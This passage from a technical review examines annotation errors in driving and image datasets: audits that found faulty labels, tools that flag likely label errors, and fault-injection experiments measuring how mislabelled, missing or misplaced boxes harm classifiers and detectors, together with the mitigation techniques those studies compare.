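| YOLOv5 | Pruned | 0.801 | 0.865 | 0.776 |
| YOLOv5 | Full | 0.806 | 0.876 | 0.844 |
| DETR | Original | 0.661 | 0.743 | 0.646 |
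| DETR | Pruned | 0.630 | 0.712 | 0.607 |
| DETR | Full | 0.700 | 0.781 | 0.755 |

The full test labels come closest to what a driver would see. Training on the full set instead of the original one raised the score on these labels by 4.4 points for Faster R-CNN, 9.1 for YOLOv5 and 10.9 for DETR. The study reports gains of "up to 9%", which is less than its own result for DETR.

A developer who had only the original test labels would instead have concluded that the better training labels made Faster R-CNN worse, because its score against those labels fell from 0.802 to 0.780. The retrained network probably found vehicles that the test labels lacked, and each of these counted as a false detection. Deleting the invalid test boxes also raised the scores of the networks trained on the original labels by 6 to 8 points, with no change to the networks.

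Removing only the clear errors from the training labels had mixed effects. When scored against the full test labels, YOLOv5 gained 2.3 points, Faster R-CNN lost 1.3 and DETR lost 3.9. Chan, Li and colleagues suggest that DETR needs a lot of data and did worse with fewer boxes, or that the wrong boxes helped it generalise. But they trained each network only once on each set of labels, so chance could explain differences of a point or two.

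The larger gains from the full set are less likely to be due to chance, but correcting errors may not be their only cause. The full set had 40% more training boxes than the original, and its training and test labels reflected the same annotator's habits. Training on the full set also gave every network its best score on the rule-based test labels, which suggests that shared habits don't fully explain the gains. The results for rule-based training are less reliable. In the published table, YOLOv5 has identical scores on three of the four test sets whether it was trained on the original or the rule-based labels, which looks like a copying error.

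*The Effect of Improving Annotation Quality on Object Detection Datasets* (Ma, Ushiku and Sagara, 2022) reports similarly mixed results outside driving. Professional annotators relabeled parts of MS COCO and Google Open Images, two large collections of everyday photographs. They followed detailed guidelines for each category, and inspectors checked their work. The researchers then compared standard detectors on the old and new labels. Performance rose for some categories and fell for others, and the pattern differed between the two datasets. Better labels therefore don't guarantee a better score, and developers can't tell how much a cleanup would improve performance from the loss measured when errors are injected.

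### How practitioners explain the errors

Saeeda and colleagues interviewed 20 experts about how annotation faults arise, which counts of faulty boxes don't explain. Their paper, *Data Annotation Errors in AI-Enabled Perception*, presented at a conference in April 2026, groups 18 error types under three dimensions of data quality.

| Dimension | Error types |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Missing attributes; no feedback loop; privacy and compliance omissions; missing edge cases; selection bias; unsynchronised or uncalibrated sensors |
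| Accuracy | Wrong class; faulty box; wrong level of detail; insufficient guidance; bias |
| Consistency | Disagreement between annotators; ambiguous instructions; ignorance of the data's purpose; poor hand-offs; limited review and logging; lack of standards; mismatched annotations across sensors |

Interviewees traced many of the errors to the instructions given to annotators. Some were too vague, leaving it unclear, for example, whether to label a pedestrian on a scooter as relevant. Others were too long, and one perception expert objected to 140-page guidelines. Carmakers' requirements pass through several suppliers and can reach annotators incomplete or altered. Annotators often don't know what the data are for, and some said they could do better work if they did.

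Errors also go unnoticed because companies can't afford to review everything by hand. When software proposes labels for people to confirm, tired or trusting annotators may accept wrong ones. One interviewee told Saeeda and colleagues about whole subsets, such as red cars, with the same mistake, possibly because a supervisor had interpreted the rules differently.

Practitioners said that missing edge cases make a system less robust in dangerous situations and that misaligned sensors harm the software that combines their data. They also said that badly drawn boxes make tracking unstable, and that boxes that are too small can cause problems for collision avoidance. These are expert judgements, and Saeeda and colleagues did not train any models to measure the effects.

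The interviews produced counts of mentions, so they don't give error rates either. Experts most often mentioned the missing feedback loop and selection bias among completeness errors, insufficient guidance among accuracy errors, and ambiguous instructions among consistency errors. A mention shows that an expert remembers or worries about a problem, so errors that nobody noticed can't come up, and one memorable failure may come up in several interviews. When four practitioners reviewed the list, one asked for a matrix of each error's severity and probability, which would require measurements from the data itself.

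### Software that finds label errors

Checking every box by hand takes a lot of work, so several tools choose which images a person should review. In *ObjectLab*, Tkachenko, Thyagarajan and Mueller (2023) compare the labels with an ordinary detector's predictions. They split the dataset into five parts, train the detector on four and run it on the fifth, then repeat until every image has predictions from a detector that wasn't trained on it.

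ObjectLab then gives each image three scores between 0 and 1. The score for a missing box is low if the detector is more than 95% confident about an object that has no label. The score for a wrong class is low if the detector confidently predicts a different class in the same place, and the score for a badly placed box is low if the nearest prediction of the same class fits it poorly. The tool combines the three scores into one, and people review the lowest-scoring images first.

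Tkachenko and colleagues reviewed the 100 lowest-scoring of MS COCO's 118,000 training images and found that 71 were mislabelled. With Faster R-CNN, a less accurate detector, they found 57. Ranking the images by ordinary detection score instead found only 22 and 17, respectively. After looking more widely at the results, they estimate that about 5% of the images have a missing box, 3% a badly placed one and 0.7% a wrong class. If these estimates are roughly right, an experiment that only changes class labels imitates the rarest of the three errors.

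ObjectLab's developers also tested it on two datasets whose errors they already knew. One contained 2,171 COCO photographs, of which 251 had natural errors, identified largely by comparing the labels with two independent relabellings, including the one by Ma, Ushiku and Sagara. When ObjectLab used the stronger detector, 49 of the 100 lowest-scoring photographs were mislabelled, compared with 43 when it used Faster R-CNN. The other dataset contained computer-generated street scenes with injected errors, and the corresponding counts were 89 and 88. Random selection would also have found about twice as many mislabelled images in the street scenes, because 22% of them had errors, compared with 12% of the photographs. ObjectLab did about four times as well as chance in both tests, so the higher counts are not evidence that injected errors are much easier to find.

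Fixy, a tool Kang and colleagues built for driving data, relies on real objects persisting over time. It links a detector's boxes from frame to frame into tracks and learns from existing labels which sizes and speeds are normal for each class. A plausible track with no human label is probably a missed object. On average, 69% of the ten highest-ranked candidates in a Lyft scene were real errors. In the fully checked Toyota scene, Fixy found 18 of the 24 missing objects.

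All these tools depend on a disagreement between the detector and the labels, so they can miss errors that the detector has learned. If annotators nearly always skip pedestrians who are half hidden by parked cars, those pedestrians count as background during training, and the detector learns to ignore them. Its output then matches the faulty labels, and the audit misses the omissions. Splitting the data into five parts prevents the detector from memorising individual mistakes, but it doesn't help here because the other four parts contain the same kind of omission.

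Several results suggest that detectors trained on faulty labels learn some of the errors they are meant to find. Tkachenko and colleagues noticed that their detectors placed boxes well except in classes whose labels also had badly placed boxes. Kang and colleagues attribute Fixy's lower precision on Lyft to a detector trained on noisy labels, whereas the Toyota detector was trained on audited ones. Penquitt and colleagues report that up to 66% of the label errors in their KITTI test remained undetected, although learned errors may not explain all of these.

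By design, ObjectLab also gives the best possible score to any box that an annotator draws where the detector finds nothing. This avoids false alarms when the detector overlooks a real object, and Tkachenko and colleagues saw no superfluous boxes in the datasets they examined. But the tool would miss most of the empty boxes that the Warwick researchers deleted from KITTI MoSeg.

*Datactive* (Yin, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tries to avoid the problem of learned errors by not using a detector trained on the faulty data. It splits the dataset into one set with only the labelled objects and another that includes the background, and trains classifiers on each that are designed to tolerate wrong labels. It then combines their predictions into a single score for how suspicious each label or stretch of background is. In experiments comparing it with six other methods on three datasets, the researchers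 found it effective at detecting both misplaced and missing boxes. But the classifiers still learn from the original annotations, so consistent annotation mistakes could probably mislead them too.

### Where injected errors should go

Real errors cluster, according to both audits and interviews. The evidence is strongest for distance and occlusion, because most of the cars left unlabeled in the 97 KITTI images were distant or occluded. Errors also cluster by class, as shown by the removed "Misc" and "Tram" boxes and the vehicle types that annotators confuse. The evidence for clustering by annotator or supervisor comes mainly from the interviews.

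Most mutation tools choose records at random. DeepCrime can confine label changes to one class, and a transition matrix can describe which classes annotators confuse, but neither accounts for how far away an object is or how much of it is hidden. Experiments that damage bounding boxes, such as those in *Evaluating the Effect of Common Annotation Faults on Object Detection Techniques* (Chan, Gujarati and colleagues, 2023), at least cover the kinds of fault that auditors find most often.

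Which boxes are deleted can matter as much as how many. A training set might contain 1,000 pedestrians, 800 of them nearby and 200 difficult to detect because they are distant or partly hidden. If a tool deletes 10% of the boxes at random, it removes about 80 nearby pedestrians and 20 difficult ones, about 10% of each group. If it instead deletes 10 nearby pedestrians and 90 difficult ones, the total is the same, but almost half of the difficult group now counts as background. A detector trained on the second set is much more likely to ignore distant pedestrians.

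Real annotation errors usually affect the test set as well as the training set, because the same people label both under the same rules. If the test labels also omit distant pedestrians, a detector that finds them scores lower than one that ignores them. A realistic experiment would therefore inject the same clustered errors into a copy of the test labels and score the detector on both the clean labels and the damaged copy. The difference between the two scores would show how much of the harm a developer with ordinary labels would miss.

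## Experiments with faulty training data in image classifiers

To measure the harm wrong labels do, researchers need a training set that has very few of them to begin with. Otherwise, the golden model is already affected by faults that nobody injected. The published driving datasets contain too many wrong labels, so a group at the University of British Columbia (UBC) used smaller collections of single images whose labels people had checked. In *The Fault in Our Data Stars* (2022), Chan and colleagues injected faults into three such collections, retrained common networks on them, and compared five techniques for limiting the harm.

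### The design of the 2022 study

The experiments used three datasets: GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs with 12,630 test images; CIFAR-10; and a set of children's chest X-rays, each labelled "normal" or "pneumonia", with 5,239 training and 624 test images. Two expert physicians had screened every X-ray.

Chan and colleagues used TF-DM to mislabel, repeat or remove a random 10%, 30% or 50% of the training images. They left the test labels unchanged. They then trained seven networks on each faulty set, without pretraining them on other images. The shallowest network, ConvNet, has three convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns, and the deepest, ResNet50, has 49.

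### Accuracy delta and its missing baseline

The study measures harm by accuracy delta (AD). This is the share of the golden model's correct answers that the faulty model loses:

AD = (test images the golden model gets right and the faulty model gets wrong) ÷ (test images the golden model gets right)

In the chest X-ray case, ResNet50 classified 90% of the test images correctly after training on clean data (the golden model), and 55% after training with 10% of the labels wrong (the faulty model). Out of every 100 images, the faulty model therefore misclassified at least 35 of the 90 that the golden model got right, so AD is at least 35/90, or 39%. If the faulty model were right on all ten images that the golden model got wrong, the two would share only 45 correct answers, and AD would be 45/90, or 50%. Chan and colleagues found that such gains were not significant, so the true value is probably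 close to 39%. The case shows how large the loss can be, but it involves only one deep network and a small dataset, so the usual loss may differ.

Because training is partly random, AD can be above zero even without faults. Suppose two networks trained on the same clean data each get 90 of 100 images right, but only 86 of these are the same images. The AD between them is 4/90, or 4.4%. A researcher can measure this no-fault value by training the golden model twice, but Chan and colleagues don't report one. This hardly matters for an AD of 39%, but an AD of 5% on the X-rays is about 28 of the 562 images that the golden model got right, and two networks trained on the same clean data might differ by as much.

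The study's repetitions may not solve this problem. Chan and colleagues evaluated each configuration 20 times, but they report an average training time of 45 minutes and a total of 33 days. That is enough time for about 1,050 training runs, and the design has roughly 900 combinations of dataset, network, fault and technique. Unless the 45 minutes covers all 20 repetitions, they trained most combinations only once, and their error bars understate how much the results vary by chance.

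### Results for traffic signs

The 2022 study reports most of its traffic-sign results only in plots. With no faults and no protective technique, ConvNet and VGG16 classified 93% of the signs correctly, ResNet50 91% and MobileNet 88%. Every network had a lower AD after removal than after mislabelling, and most still learned effectively with half the images removed. Repetition had similar effects to removal.

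The group's 2021 ensemble study used a partly different set of seven networks. On clean traffic-sign data, VGG16 scored 94.7%, LeNet 93.3%, a small convolutional network 90.9%, ResNet50 88.6%, AlexNet 86.9%, a plain fully connected network 84.7% and a recurrent network 71.5%. Chan and colleagues also combined all seven by majority vote, so an answer needed at least four votes.

| Training data | Accuracy of the best single network (%) | Accuracy of the seven-network vote (%) | AD of the vote (%) |
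|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.7 | 92.4 | 0 |
| 30% repeated | 93.2 | 92.0 | 0.03 |
| 30% removed | 86.4 | 88.3 | 0.19 |
| 30% mislabelled | 89.0 | 91.6 | 0.60 |

Removal reduced accuracy more than mislabelling did, the reverse of the order in the 2022 study. The two studies used different networks, but accuracy and AD are also inconsistent within this table. Removal lowered the vote's accuracy by 4.1 points, yet the corresponding AD is only 0.19%.

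The discrepancy arises because the ensemble version of AD counts only the test images that every golden network classified correctly. The recurrent network classified 71.5% of the test images correctly, so at least 28.5% are excluded, likely including most of the difficult ones. An AD of 0.19% on the remaining images accounts for at most 0.14 of the 4.1 points, so nearly all the harm was in the excluded images. The rule also makes the AD for clean data zero by definition, so that figure can't serve as a no-fault baseline. The AD of an ensemble can't be compared fairly with that of a single network either, because the single network's AD covers more images and harder ones.

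Networks that scored well on clean data did not always tolerate faults best. On the traffic signs, the shallower networks were generally more resilient than the deeper ones, though the recurrent network was the least resilient. Repeating 30% of the images sometimes did more harm than repeating 50%. Chan and colleagues point out that when a tool repeats nearly every image, the network trains on almost the same set twice.

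Random removal probably did less harm because GTSRB's training images, like the frames of a driving recording, aren't independent. They come in series of about 30 shots of the same physical sign, so deleting half the images at random still leaves about 15 of each sign.

### Five ways to limit the damage

Chan and colleagues surveyed more than 200 articles and selected one representative technique for each of five approaches. All five techniques target wrong labels, because they found no adequate technique for removed data and none for repeated data.

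Label smoothing makes the recorded answer slightly less certain. If *p*ᵢ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others, *K* is the number of classes and α sets the strength, the new target for class *i* is

*q*ᵢ = (1 − α)*p*ᵢ + α/*K*

With three classes and α = 0.1, label smoothing changes the label [0, 1, 0] to [0.033, 0.933, 0.033]. With the original label, the network can always reduce its training error by becoming more certain, even about a mislabelled image. Smoothing prevents this above 93.3% certainty. The study used a variant called label relaxation, which can divide the remainder unequally among the other classes, as in [0.044, 0.933, 0.022].

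Label correction trains a second network alongside the first to find and replace wrong labels. The second network needs some examples with labels known to be correct. In an injection experiment, researchers can leave part of the data undamaged for this purpose, but a carmaker would have to pay people to check labels. With half the labels wrong, ResNet50 with label correction had the lowest AD of all the techniques on CIFAR-10 and the X-rays, but the second highest on the traffic signs. Chan and colleagues think the second network was too simple to handle the 43 classes of traffic signs.

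Robust loss changes the function that training minimizes. The usual function, cross-entropy, is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gives to the recorded label. The loss is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. An image whose wrong label gets a low probability can therefore count more than 40 times as much as an image whose label gets a high one. Robust loss combines two terms that are less sensitive to wrong labels, an "active" term for the labelled class and a "passive" term for the other classes. The passive term offsets the active term's tendency to make the network learn too little, but not enough for the shallow ConvNet, whose accuracy on clean traffic signs fell from 93% to 77%.

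Knowledge distillation trains a teacher network and then a student, which learns from both the labels and the teacher's probabilities. The teacher's raw scores are divided by a setting called temperature before they are converted to probabilities. Raw scores of 4, 2 and 0 become 87%, 12% and 2% at a temperature of 1, but 67%, 24% and 9% at a temperature of 2. The higher temperature gives the student more information about which wrong classes are plausible. In this study, teacher and student had the same architecture. The technique helped ResNet50 on traffic signs when 10% of the labels were wrong. When 30% and 50% were wrong, its AD rose to 42% and 55%, higher than with no technique, because the student also learned the teacher's mistakes.

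The ensemble in this study consisted of five separately trained networks that voted, so at least three had to agree. The table lists each technique's AD in the X-ray case, its accuracy on traffic signs after training on clean data, and its computational overhead relative to one ordinary network.

| Technique | AD, X-rays with 10% wrong labels | Clean traffic signs, ResNet50 | Clean traffic signs, ConvNet | Cost |
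|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | at least 39% | 91% | 93% | – |
| Label smoothing | 5% | 96% | 92% | the smallest increase in training time |
| Label correction | 29% | 86% | 79% | more training time than most |
| Robust loss | 15% | 94% | 77% | varies |
| Knowledge distillation | 13% | 97% | 97% | 1.5 times the training time |
| Ensemble | 5% | 96% | 96% | about 5 times the training and 5 times the computation in use |

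Across networks, faults and datasets, Chan and colleagues rank ensembles first and label smoothing second, and recommend smoothing where computing power is limited. But their method favours the ensemble, because they built it from the five networks with the lowest AD without protection, which excluded ResNet50. Some of the improvement from 39% to 5% in the X-ray case may therefore come from replacing ResNet50 with networks that tolerate faults better. Label smoothing reached the same 5% with ResNet50 itself, which is more impressive in this case.

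Comparing an ensemble with the best single network is a fairer test. In the 2021 study, voting did 2.6 points better than the best network when 30% of the traffic signs had wrong labels, but 2.3 points worse when the labels were clean. A developer who already knows which network tolerates faults best gains much less from voting than the X-ray case suggests.

### Why a vote corrects some faults and not others

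Chan and colleagues illustrate the benefit of voting with a 70 km/h speed-limit sign. AlexNet recognised the sign after training on clean labels, but misclassified it as a right-curve warning when 30% of the labels were wrong. Four of the seven networks still classified it correctly, so the ensemble did too. With 50% wrong labels, four networks were wrong, but each predicted a different class. No class had a majority, and a car could respond to this disagreement by alerting the driver. A rule that accepts the most common prediction would have chosen the right sign, which had three votes against one for each wrong class.

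The networks make different mistakes partly because their designs differ and partly because the injected faults are random. Uniform noise spreads the wrong labels evenly across the classes, so the networks are less likely to give the same wrong answer. But if annotators regularly label one sign as another, every network learns from the same misleading examples, and even a unanimous vote can be wrong.

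Networks also fail together on images that are difficult for all of them. When the researchers removed 30% of the CIFAR-10 images, cats were affected most, and the ensemble usually mistook them for dogs or frogs. Dogs were hardly affected, although they had also been difficult before the removal. For the traffic signs, only two of the four classes most affected by wrong labels had been among the six with the most errors before. Developers therefore can't use a clean model's weak classes to predict which classes faults will harm most. Going from three networks to five helped more than going from five to seven.

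*Building resilient ML applications using ensembles against faulty training data*, Chan's 2026 doctoral thesis, again finds that ensembles are the most resilient technique, especially when their members differ in architecture. The thesis also identifies two obstacles to using them: there are too many possible combinations of networks to try them all, and incorrect networks sometimes outvote correct ones.

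An ensemble's accuracy depends heavily on which networks it combines. *D-semble* (Chan, Gujarati and colleagues, 2025) compared all 35 ways to choose three of seven networks for CIFAR-10. At the same level of mislabelling, the best and worst combinations differed by up to 0.38 in balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for each class, so rare classes count as much as common ones. D-semble searches for good combinations with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and varies the best candidates. Its ensembles beat the best single network on the three datasets, but an ensemble picked at random beat that network by only 4%.

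*ReMlX* (Chan, Gujarati and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem of networks that are wrong outvoting one that is right. In one example, ConvNet and DeconvNet misclassified a "no vehicles" sign as a 100 km/h limit and outvoted VGG11, which had classified it correctly. Giving more weight to the more accurate networks wouldn't have helped, since VGG11 had the lowest overall accuracy of the three (72%, against 85% and 82%). Maps of the pixels that influenced each answer showed that the first two networks relied on the blank interior of the circle, while VGG11 relied on its thick outline. ReMlX therefore gives a network more weight when it relies on different parts of the image from the others. The researchers found ReMlX 12% more resilient but 15% slower than the best competing method, which learns how to weight the networks from their outputs.

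Another experiment measured how often networks fail together. ConvNet, ResNet50 and VGG11 were trained on traffic signs, first with clean labels and then with 30% of the labels wrong.

| Networks that were right | Share of test signs, clean labels | Share of test signs, 30% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 79% | 58% |
| Two | 15% | 24% |
| One | 3% | 12% |
| None | 1% | 4% |

A majority vote is right in the first two rows, so its accuracy fell from about 94% to 82%. When trained with the wrong labels, each network was right about 78% of the time on average. If their mistakes had been unrelated, all three would have been wrong on only about 1% of the signs, and the vote would have been right on almost 88%. Combining the networks' individual accuracies as if they were independent would therefore overstate the ensemble's safety.

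### Clustered errors and newer networks

D-semble and ReMlX used Cleanlab, a program that finds probable label errors, to estimate which classes get confused in each dataset. They then added wrong labels in the same pattern, scaled up to the desired error rate. The Gini coefficient measures how unevenly these errors were spread. It is 0 if all confusions are equally common and close to 1 if a few account for nearly all the errors. It was 0.6 for CIFAR-10 and 0.95 for GTSRB.

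The coefficient for GTSRB is weaker evidence than it looks, because 43 classes allow 43 × 42 = 1,806 different confusions. If Cleanlab had flagged only 90 images, each for a different confusion, the coefficient would still have been 0.95. The coefficient for CIFAR-10 is more convincing because the estimated pattern of confusions resembled the pattern found when people relabelled the same images.

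Chan and colleagues found that, with these clustered errors, D-semble's ensembles had a balanced accuracy on traffic signs of 0.81 at 30% mislabelling, 0.85 at 30% removal and 0.87 at 30% repetition. Mislabelling was now the most harmful fault, 6 points worse than repetition. In the 2021 study, which used uniform noise, the gap was only 0.4 points. The networks, ensemble size and measure also changed between the studies, so the clustering may not explain the whole difference. But one would expect a larger gap if clustered errors are harder for an ensemble to outvote.

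Results for combined faults also differed between the two studies. The 2022 study found that adding removal or repetition to mislabelling made no significant difference. In *ReMlX*, Chan and colleagues combined equal amounts of mislabelling and removal, and performance dropped more steeply once the total exceeded 30%.

These later studies extend the earlier ones but don't confirm them independently, since the same group ran both with the same fault injector and the same three datasets. Chan and colleagues list the code and data for ReMlX as reviewed and reproducible, which makes it easier for outsiders to repeat the work. Most of the networks are also old. *ReMlX* adds two versions of EfficientNetV2, an architecture from 2021, but the other seven networks date from 2017 or earlier.

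A more important limitation is that developers now often adapt networks pretrained on a large general collection of images. Chan and colleagues trained from scratch in 2021 because they had not examined how faulty data affect adapted networks, and in 2022 they excluded techniques that rely on pretrained weights. Pretraining might reduce the harm, because the network already recognises shapes and textures before it is trained on wrong labels. But it might make little difference for a rare sign with few examples, where a few wrong labels can cause errors in any network. The percentages from 2021 and 2022 therefore describe small networks trained from scratch and can't be used to predict how much faulty data would harm a current perception system.

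### From cropped signs to a road scene

Classifying GTSRB images is easier than the task a car faces, because each image is a close crop with the sign near the centre, whereas a car must first find the sign. The studies contain some evidence that the cropping matters. At 30% uniform mislabelling, the seven-network vote had an AD of 17% on CIFAR-10 and 0.6% on GTSRB. Chan and colleagues attribute the higher ADs on CIFAR-10 partly to background objects in its images, which are also common in street scenes.

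However, the number of classes could explain part of the gap. When a tool spreads 30% wrong labels evenly over the nine wrong classes of CIFAR-10, the right label outnumbers each wrong one by 21 to 1, compared with 98 to 1 in GTSRB. A driving system that sorts objects into a few broad classes, such as car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian, would have a lower ratio than either dataset at the same error rate.

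These tests classify single images, whereas a car captures many frames of the same sign as it approaches. Its software can therefore correct a random mistake in one frame by combining the classifier's answers over time. If consistent labelling errors have caused the network to confuse two signs, however, it will probably repeat the mistake across frames, and combining the answers won't help. AD doesn't distinguish random mistakes from repeated ones. It also counts every misclassified image equally, so reading a 70 km/h limit as 80 km/h affects the score as much as reading a stop sign as a speed limit.

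## Experiments with faulty annotations in object detectors

A faulty label in a classification dataset is always a wrong class, but an annotation for object detection consists of a class and a box, so annotators can make more kinds of mistake, and each affects training differently. If a cyclist's box is labelled "pedestrian", the detector still learns that something is there. If the box is missing, the cyclist is treated as background and the detector is penalised for finding them. A superfluous box trains the detector to see a patch of road or wall as an object. A box of the wrong size or in the wrong place has the right class but includes background or misses part of the object, which makes the object's appearance and outline harder to learn.

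### When a box counts as right

Benchmarks compare a detected box with the labelled one by their intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the total area they cover. If the correct box around a pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector draws a box of the same size 15 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 25 × 100 = 2,500 pixels. Together they cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 2,500 = 5,500 pixels, so the IoU is 0.45. This is below the usual threshold of 0.5, so the detection counts as false and the pedestrian as missed, although the detector found them. With a shift of 10 pixels, the IoU would be 0.6 and the detection would count.

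If a bounding box is shifted sideways by a fraction *s* of its width, its IoU with the original box is (1 − *s*)/(1 + *s*), which falls to 0.5 when *s* is one third. The box around a car 150 pixels wide can shift by 50 pixels before the IoU drops below 0.5, but the box around a distant pedestrian 12 pixels wide can shift by only 4. An annotation error of the same number of pixels therefore lowers the IoU more for small objects.

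Average precision (AP) combines these decisions into a score for one class. Researchers rank the detector's boxes by confidence and, at each correct box, record the share of boxes so far that are correct. If an image contains two cars and the detector's three "car" boxes are right, wrong and right in that order, the shares are 1/1 and 2/3, and AP is their average, 0.83. Each object the detector misses adds a zero to the average. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes. A stricter version, mAP50–95, also averages over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

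### Five faults in road scenes

In 2023, the UBC group extended its work on classifiers to detection. Chan and colleagues built the Object Detection Fault Injector (ODFI), which damages a chosen percentage of the annotations in a training set. It offers five faults:

- a wrong class
- a class from a different group (superclass), such as "person" for a traffic light
- a missing annotation
- a redundant annotation, which is a copy of an existing one at a random position
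- an incorrect box, which ODFI moves to a random position and shrinks by 30%

The last fault is more drastic than its name suggests, because a box at a random position will often not touch its object at all. The effect is then the same as deleting a correct box and adding an empty one, which is a mistake few annotators make.

Two of the three datasets concern driving, and the third consists of chest X-rays. COCO-Traffic has 11,544 training images of traffic scenes from the COCO photographs, and the CARLA dataset has 1,600 images from a driving simulator. Neither driving dataset has images from a camera mounted on a real car. The COCO labels contain natural errors, so even the golden model was trained on some faulty data. The detectors were the two-stage Faster R-CNN and two versions of the single-stage YOLOv3, one built on a small network (MobileNet) and one on a larger network (DarkNet53).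 All three started from pretrained weights, unlike the classifiers in the group's earlier experiments.

Chan and colleagues first put one fault into each of 10% or 30% of the images and found no significant effect. COCO-Traffic has about seven annotations per image, so these faults damaged only 1.4% and about 4% of the annotations, respectively. They found an effect when they damaged 10% and 30% of all annotations.

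They also object to mAP because it treats all false detections alike. One of their test images would score 0.57 whether the detector misses a person and reports a train, or mistakes a bus for a train. Their own metric, object precision delta (OPD), leaves out objects that the golden model got wrong and calculates precision as

TP ÷ (TP + *w* × FP)

where TP and FP are the numbers of right and false detections so far. The weight *w* is 0.5 if the detector chose a wrong class from the right group and 2 if it chose one from another group. In the example with two cars, the score of 0.83 becomes 0.90 if the false detection was a confusion with another vehicle and 0.75 if it was a confusion with something else.

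With 10% wrong classes in COCO-Traffic, the mAP of YOLOv3 with DarkNet53 fell from 0.43 to 0.39, but its OPD fell from 0.49 to 0.34. With 10% wrong boxes, YOLOv3 with MobileNet lost only about 0.01 in mAP and 0.08 in OPD. Chan and colleagues conclude that badly placed boxes cause confusion between groups, particularly for small objects such as people and stop signs. The size of these drops depends partly on the weights, which the researchers chose after trying several combinations.

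Redundant boxes did the least harm on every dataset. The other four faults all reduced robustness significantly, and the study doesn't rank them. An ensemble of the three detectors was the most robust overall, though on CARLA it did worse than Faster R-CNN alone.

The study also concludes that single-stage detectors are more robust in crowded scenes, but the evidence is weak. COCO-Traffic averages 7.2 objects per test image, the X-rays 5.4 and CARLA 1.4. The paper counts the X-rays among the crowded datasets on which single-stage detectors did better, but also reports that Faster R-CNN had the highest OPD on them. On COCO-Traffic, the other crowded dataset, Faster R-CNN had a lower mAP even without injected faults (34.6, against 43.5 and 43.3 for the two YOLO versions), so a lower mAP with faults doesn't necessarily mean that it lost more.

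### Noise in boxes and outlines

ODFI either damages a box or leaves it unchanged. In *Quantifying the Effects of Ground Truth Annotation Quality on Object Detection*, Agnew, Eising and colleagues (2023) instead varied how inaccurate the annotations were. They added uniform and radial noise to boxes and to masks, the polygons that trace an object's outline. They then trained Mask R-CNN, which predicts both, on COCO and on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. The table gives the loss of mAP, on a scale from 0 to 1, at the highest noise level.

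| Dataset and noise | Loss for boxes | Loss for masks |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, uniform | 0.185 | 0.208 |
| COCO, radial | 0.118 | 0.064 |
| Cityscapes, uniform | 0.147 | 0.142 |
| Cityscapes, radial | 0.101 | 0.033 |

Mask R-CNN usually scores around 0.4 on COCO, so a loss of 0.185 is close to half. Average precision fell for every class except motorcycles. That exception is probably due to chance rather than a tolerance for bad outlines, since the score for a class with few examples can rise or fall a little at random. The losses differed between classes, so a developer can't infer the effect on pedestrians from the average over all classes.

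### YOLOv8 and Faster R-CNN in a student thesis

Michielsen's (2024) bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Every human makes mistakes*, compared more levels of damage. Michielsen damaged 10% to 50% of the annotations in steps of 10 percentage points and measured mAP50–95 on clean test data. The main dataset was PASCAL VOC 2012, which contains everyday photographs in 20 classes. Michielsen trained YOLOv8 on it three times at each level but Faster R-CNN only once.

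| Fault in PASCAL VOC | YOLOv8 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Missing boxes | 0.541 clean, 0.519 at 30%, 0.462 at 50% | down 12% at the 10% level |
| Small extra boxes | between 0.534 and 0.545 throughout | down 18% at the 10% level |
| Inaccurate boxes | down 10% at the 40% level | almost the same as YOLOv8 |
| Wrong classes | down 12% at the 50% level | down 48% at the 50% level |

Michielsen concludes that YOLOv8 is sensitive to wrong classes at every level but resilient to a few missing or inaccurate boxes. Wrong classes did lower its performance steadily. At the 50% level, however, missing boxes lowered its performance by about 15%, more than wrong classes did.

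The thesis also suggests that extra boxes regularise YOLOv8, keeping it from fitting the training images too closely. The scores show only that the extra boxes did little harm. YOLOv8's clean score varied between about 0.54 and 0.55 from one set of runs to another, as much as it varied with the number of extra boxes. At the strictest threshold, an IoU of 0.95, its score fell from 0.14 to 0.12, so its predicted boxes became less precise.

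The gap between the detectors has several possible causes. YOLOv8 came pretrained on COCO, whose 80 classes include all 20 in PASCAL VOC, so it had already been trained on every class with mostly correct labels. It also trained for 100 passes through the data, while Faster R-CNN trained for only ten. The 48% loss is therefore weak evidence about two-stage detectors in general.

Michielsen also trained YOLOv8 once on VisDrone, a set of drone images with an average of 54 objects each, most of them small. With half the boxes missing, mAP fell by about 30%, twice the loss on PASCAL VOC. Inaccurate boxes lowered it by 35%. Many road users in a driving image are just as small, so these results may apply to driving better than those on ordinary photographs.

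### Where the studies disagree

The studies disagree most about superfluous boxes. Chan and colleagues found them the mildest fault, while in the thesis they hurt Faster R-CNN but not YOLOv8. *Combating noisy labels in object detection datasets* (2022) ranked them second in harm, behind uniform label noise and ahead of missing boxes. How each tool makes the boxes may partly explain the disagreement. ODFI copies a real annotation, so the extra box keeps a plausible class and size for the scene. Michielsen drew the size from a wide range and the class at random from all 20, which adds as many false examples to a rare class as to a common one.

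The size of the error in an "inaccurate box" also differs greatly between the two studies. Michielsen moved the centre by 10% and changed the width and height by 10% in each direction. If those percentages refer to the box itself, the IoU with the original stays above about 0.6, whereas ODFI can reduce it to zero. A setting of 30% therefore doesn't produce the same fault in both studies.

Results on driving data are just as mixed. Chadwick and Newman (2019) corrupted 25% and 50% of the annotations in KITTI, and Michielsen reports that they found severe losses in performance from all types of fault. *Building Blocks for Robust and Effective Semi-Supervised Real-World Object Detection* (2025) found that wrong classes and noisy boxes did about equal harm on KITTI. In that experiment, only 10% of the dataset had labels, and 20% class noise left 86.8% of the labels correct, not 80%. This would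 be consistent with a tool that chose replacement labels at random from three classes, including the correct one, so the class noise may have been milder than the 20% setting implies.

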